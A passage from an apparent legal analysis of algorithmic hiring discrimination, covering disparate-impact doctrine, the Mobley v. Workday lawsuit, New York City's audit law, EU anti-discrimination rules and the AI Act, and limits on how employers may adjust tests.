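Under the opinion's second step, an employer could probably justify a model like those of pymetrics by saying that it looks for people who resemble current staff. The case would then depend on the third step, where the applicant needs to find an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap. Predictive multiplicity means that such a model may exist, but the applicant rarely has the data to build it.

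The opinion is part of a wider retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies promised to apply civil rights law to automated systems. The EEOC later deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact from algorithms (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies towards decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

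None of this changes the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that withdrawing the hiring guidelines would remove a safe harbour for employers who have validated their tests, but leave them open to lawsuits. State law may become more important. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

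Courts have also limited how far balanced overall results can protect an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals. An employer that relies on a pooled audit could face a similar objection.

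The law on combined grounds is less settled. Since *DeGraffenreid*, some federal courts have accepted claims by Black women as a group, and California added protection for combinations of traits to its statutes in 2024. But in 1979 guidance, federal agencies told employers that they need not compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination. That assumption is unsafe because the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women can have no adverse impact by race or sex, yet it rejects every Black woman and white man.

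The Supreme Court may soon decide how much group comparisons matter in claims of intentional discrimination. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a suit by parents who say a Maryland school district designed its policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the suit because these children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a policy aimed at the group cuts its share of places from 45% to 30%. The group's share of places then matches its share of applicants, so a test that requires a gap between the two would miss the intent.

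### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court test of hiring software is still at an early stage. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its systems and got none. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers (Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025)).

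In 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree with Workday, but the judge disagreed and in July 2026 refused to allow an immediate appeal. The June opinion does not address age discrimination law.

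In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their allegation that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces and so repeats old biases. Workday denies this and says its customers control who gets rejected. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

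So far the case has produced little evidence about how the software treats any group. The judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday said in its November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

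The company adds that the plaintiffs report being rejected or ignored in the same way by 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and by nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected wherever they applied. A better test would compare selection rates by age and race at both kinds of employer.

The case also depends on where bias enters a system. The researcher Edwin Eboigbe distinguishes written discriminatory rules, patterns that a model learned from biased data, and design choices that nobody tested (Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026)). Disparate-treatment law covers the written rules and disparate-impact law covers the learned patterns, while the law on untested choices is still undeveloped. If courts adopt the Justice Department's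 reading, applicants would lose much of their protection against learned patterns that nobody intended.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations, which is more than the federal guidelines call for.

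The law does not require ratios for age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 200 people in an audit of 10,000. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue.

Auditors may pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The 2023 audit of pymetrics pooled results this way. Pooling can hide gaps at individual positions.

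Few employers appear to comply with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But when New York's state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025, the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

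The city council defined the law's racial categories by reference to federal workforce reports, so the end of those reports could also allow employers to dispute which categories still apply.

### What European law asks for

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts decide case by case whether a gap is large enough to need justification. Which groups are protected also depends on the setting. EU directives forbid discrimination based on ethnicity and sex both at work and in the sale of goods and services, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. National laws often go further.

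The EU's top court has been reluctant to combine grounds of discrimination. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a retired lecturer wanted a survivor's pension for his male partner. The scheme required couples to have married or formed a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, and Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until Parris was 64. Only gay people of his generation faced this obstacle. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that the two combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

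A 2023 EU directive on pay recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds. Member states had until June 2026 to apply it. But it does not require employers to collect data on the other grounds, so an employer may lack the figures needed to detect such discrimination.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must adequately represent the people on whom customers will use the system. Where appropriate, developers must also state in the instructions how well the system works for specific groups, which need not be protected groups. For example, the developer of a hospital tool could report results for patients with limited English.

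The Act does not name a fairness metric or a maximum gap. These duties will apply from December 2027 to areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### What an auditor may add and an employer may not adjust

Neither Title VII nor Local Law 144 stops an auditor from testing each position separately, adding age and disability, or searching for groups that nobody has named. The law firm Littler notes that American employers may ask workers about their demographics even without a federal report. From July 2027, Colorado will require employers to keep reporting in the old federal format. In Europe, an auditor must also meet the conditions for using sensitive data.

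Acting on the results is riskier. The employer that interviews 50% of group A and 32% of group B could reach a ratio of 0.8 by lowering the cut-off score for B and interviewing eight more people. If the groups are races or sexes, this is illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban would rule out many of the group-specific thresholds that fairness researchers recommend.

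An employer can also break the law by throwing out test results because of a racial disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 58% of white firefighters and 32% of Black firefighters in New Haven passed a promotion exam for lieutenants, a ratio of 0.54. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the low ratio alone was not strong evidence that the city would have lost such a suit, and the city had no other strong evidence.

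It is less clear whether an employer choosing among equally accurate models, before using any of them, may pick the one with the smallest racial gap. The *Ricci* majority said employers may consider how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that follows this advice may not look for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap, and an applicant could later use the existence of such a model against it in court.

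The law on voluntary affirmative action is also uncertain. The EEOC withdrew its guidelines in July 2026, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that this does not reverse the Supreme Court rulings that allowed some plans. In the EU, an employer may sometimes prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, provided it considers each candidate individually. The EU's top court has rejected automatic preferences and preferences for less qualified candidates.

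An employer takes less legal risk by removing a requirement that doesn't predict performance, as the power company in *Griggs* could have done with its diploma rule. Comparing groups gives the employer a reason to check the requirement, and the change applies to every applicant.
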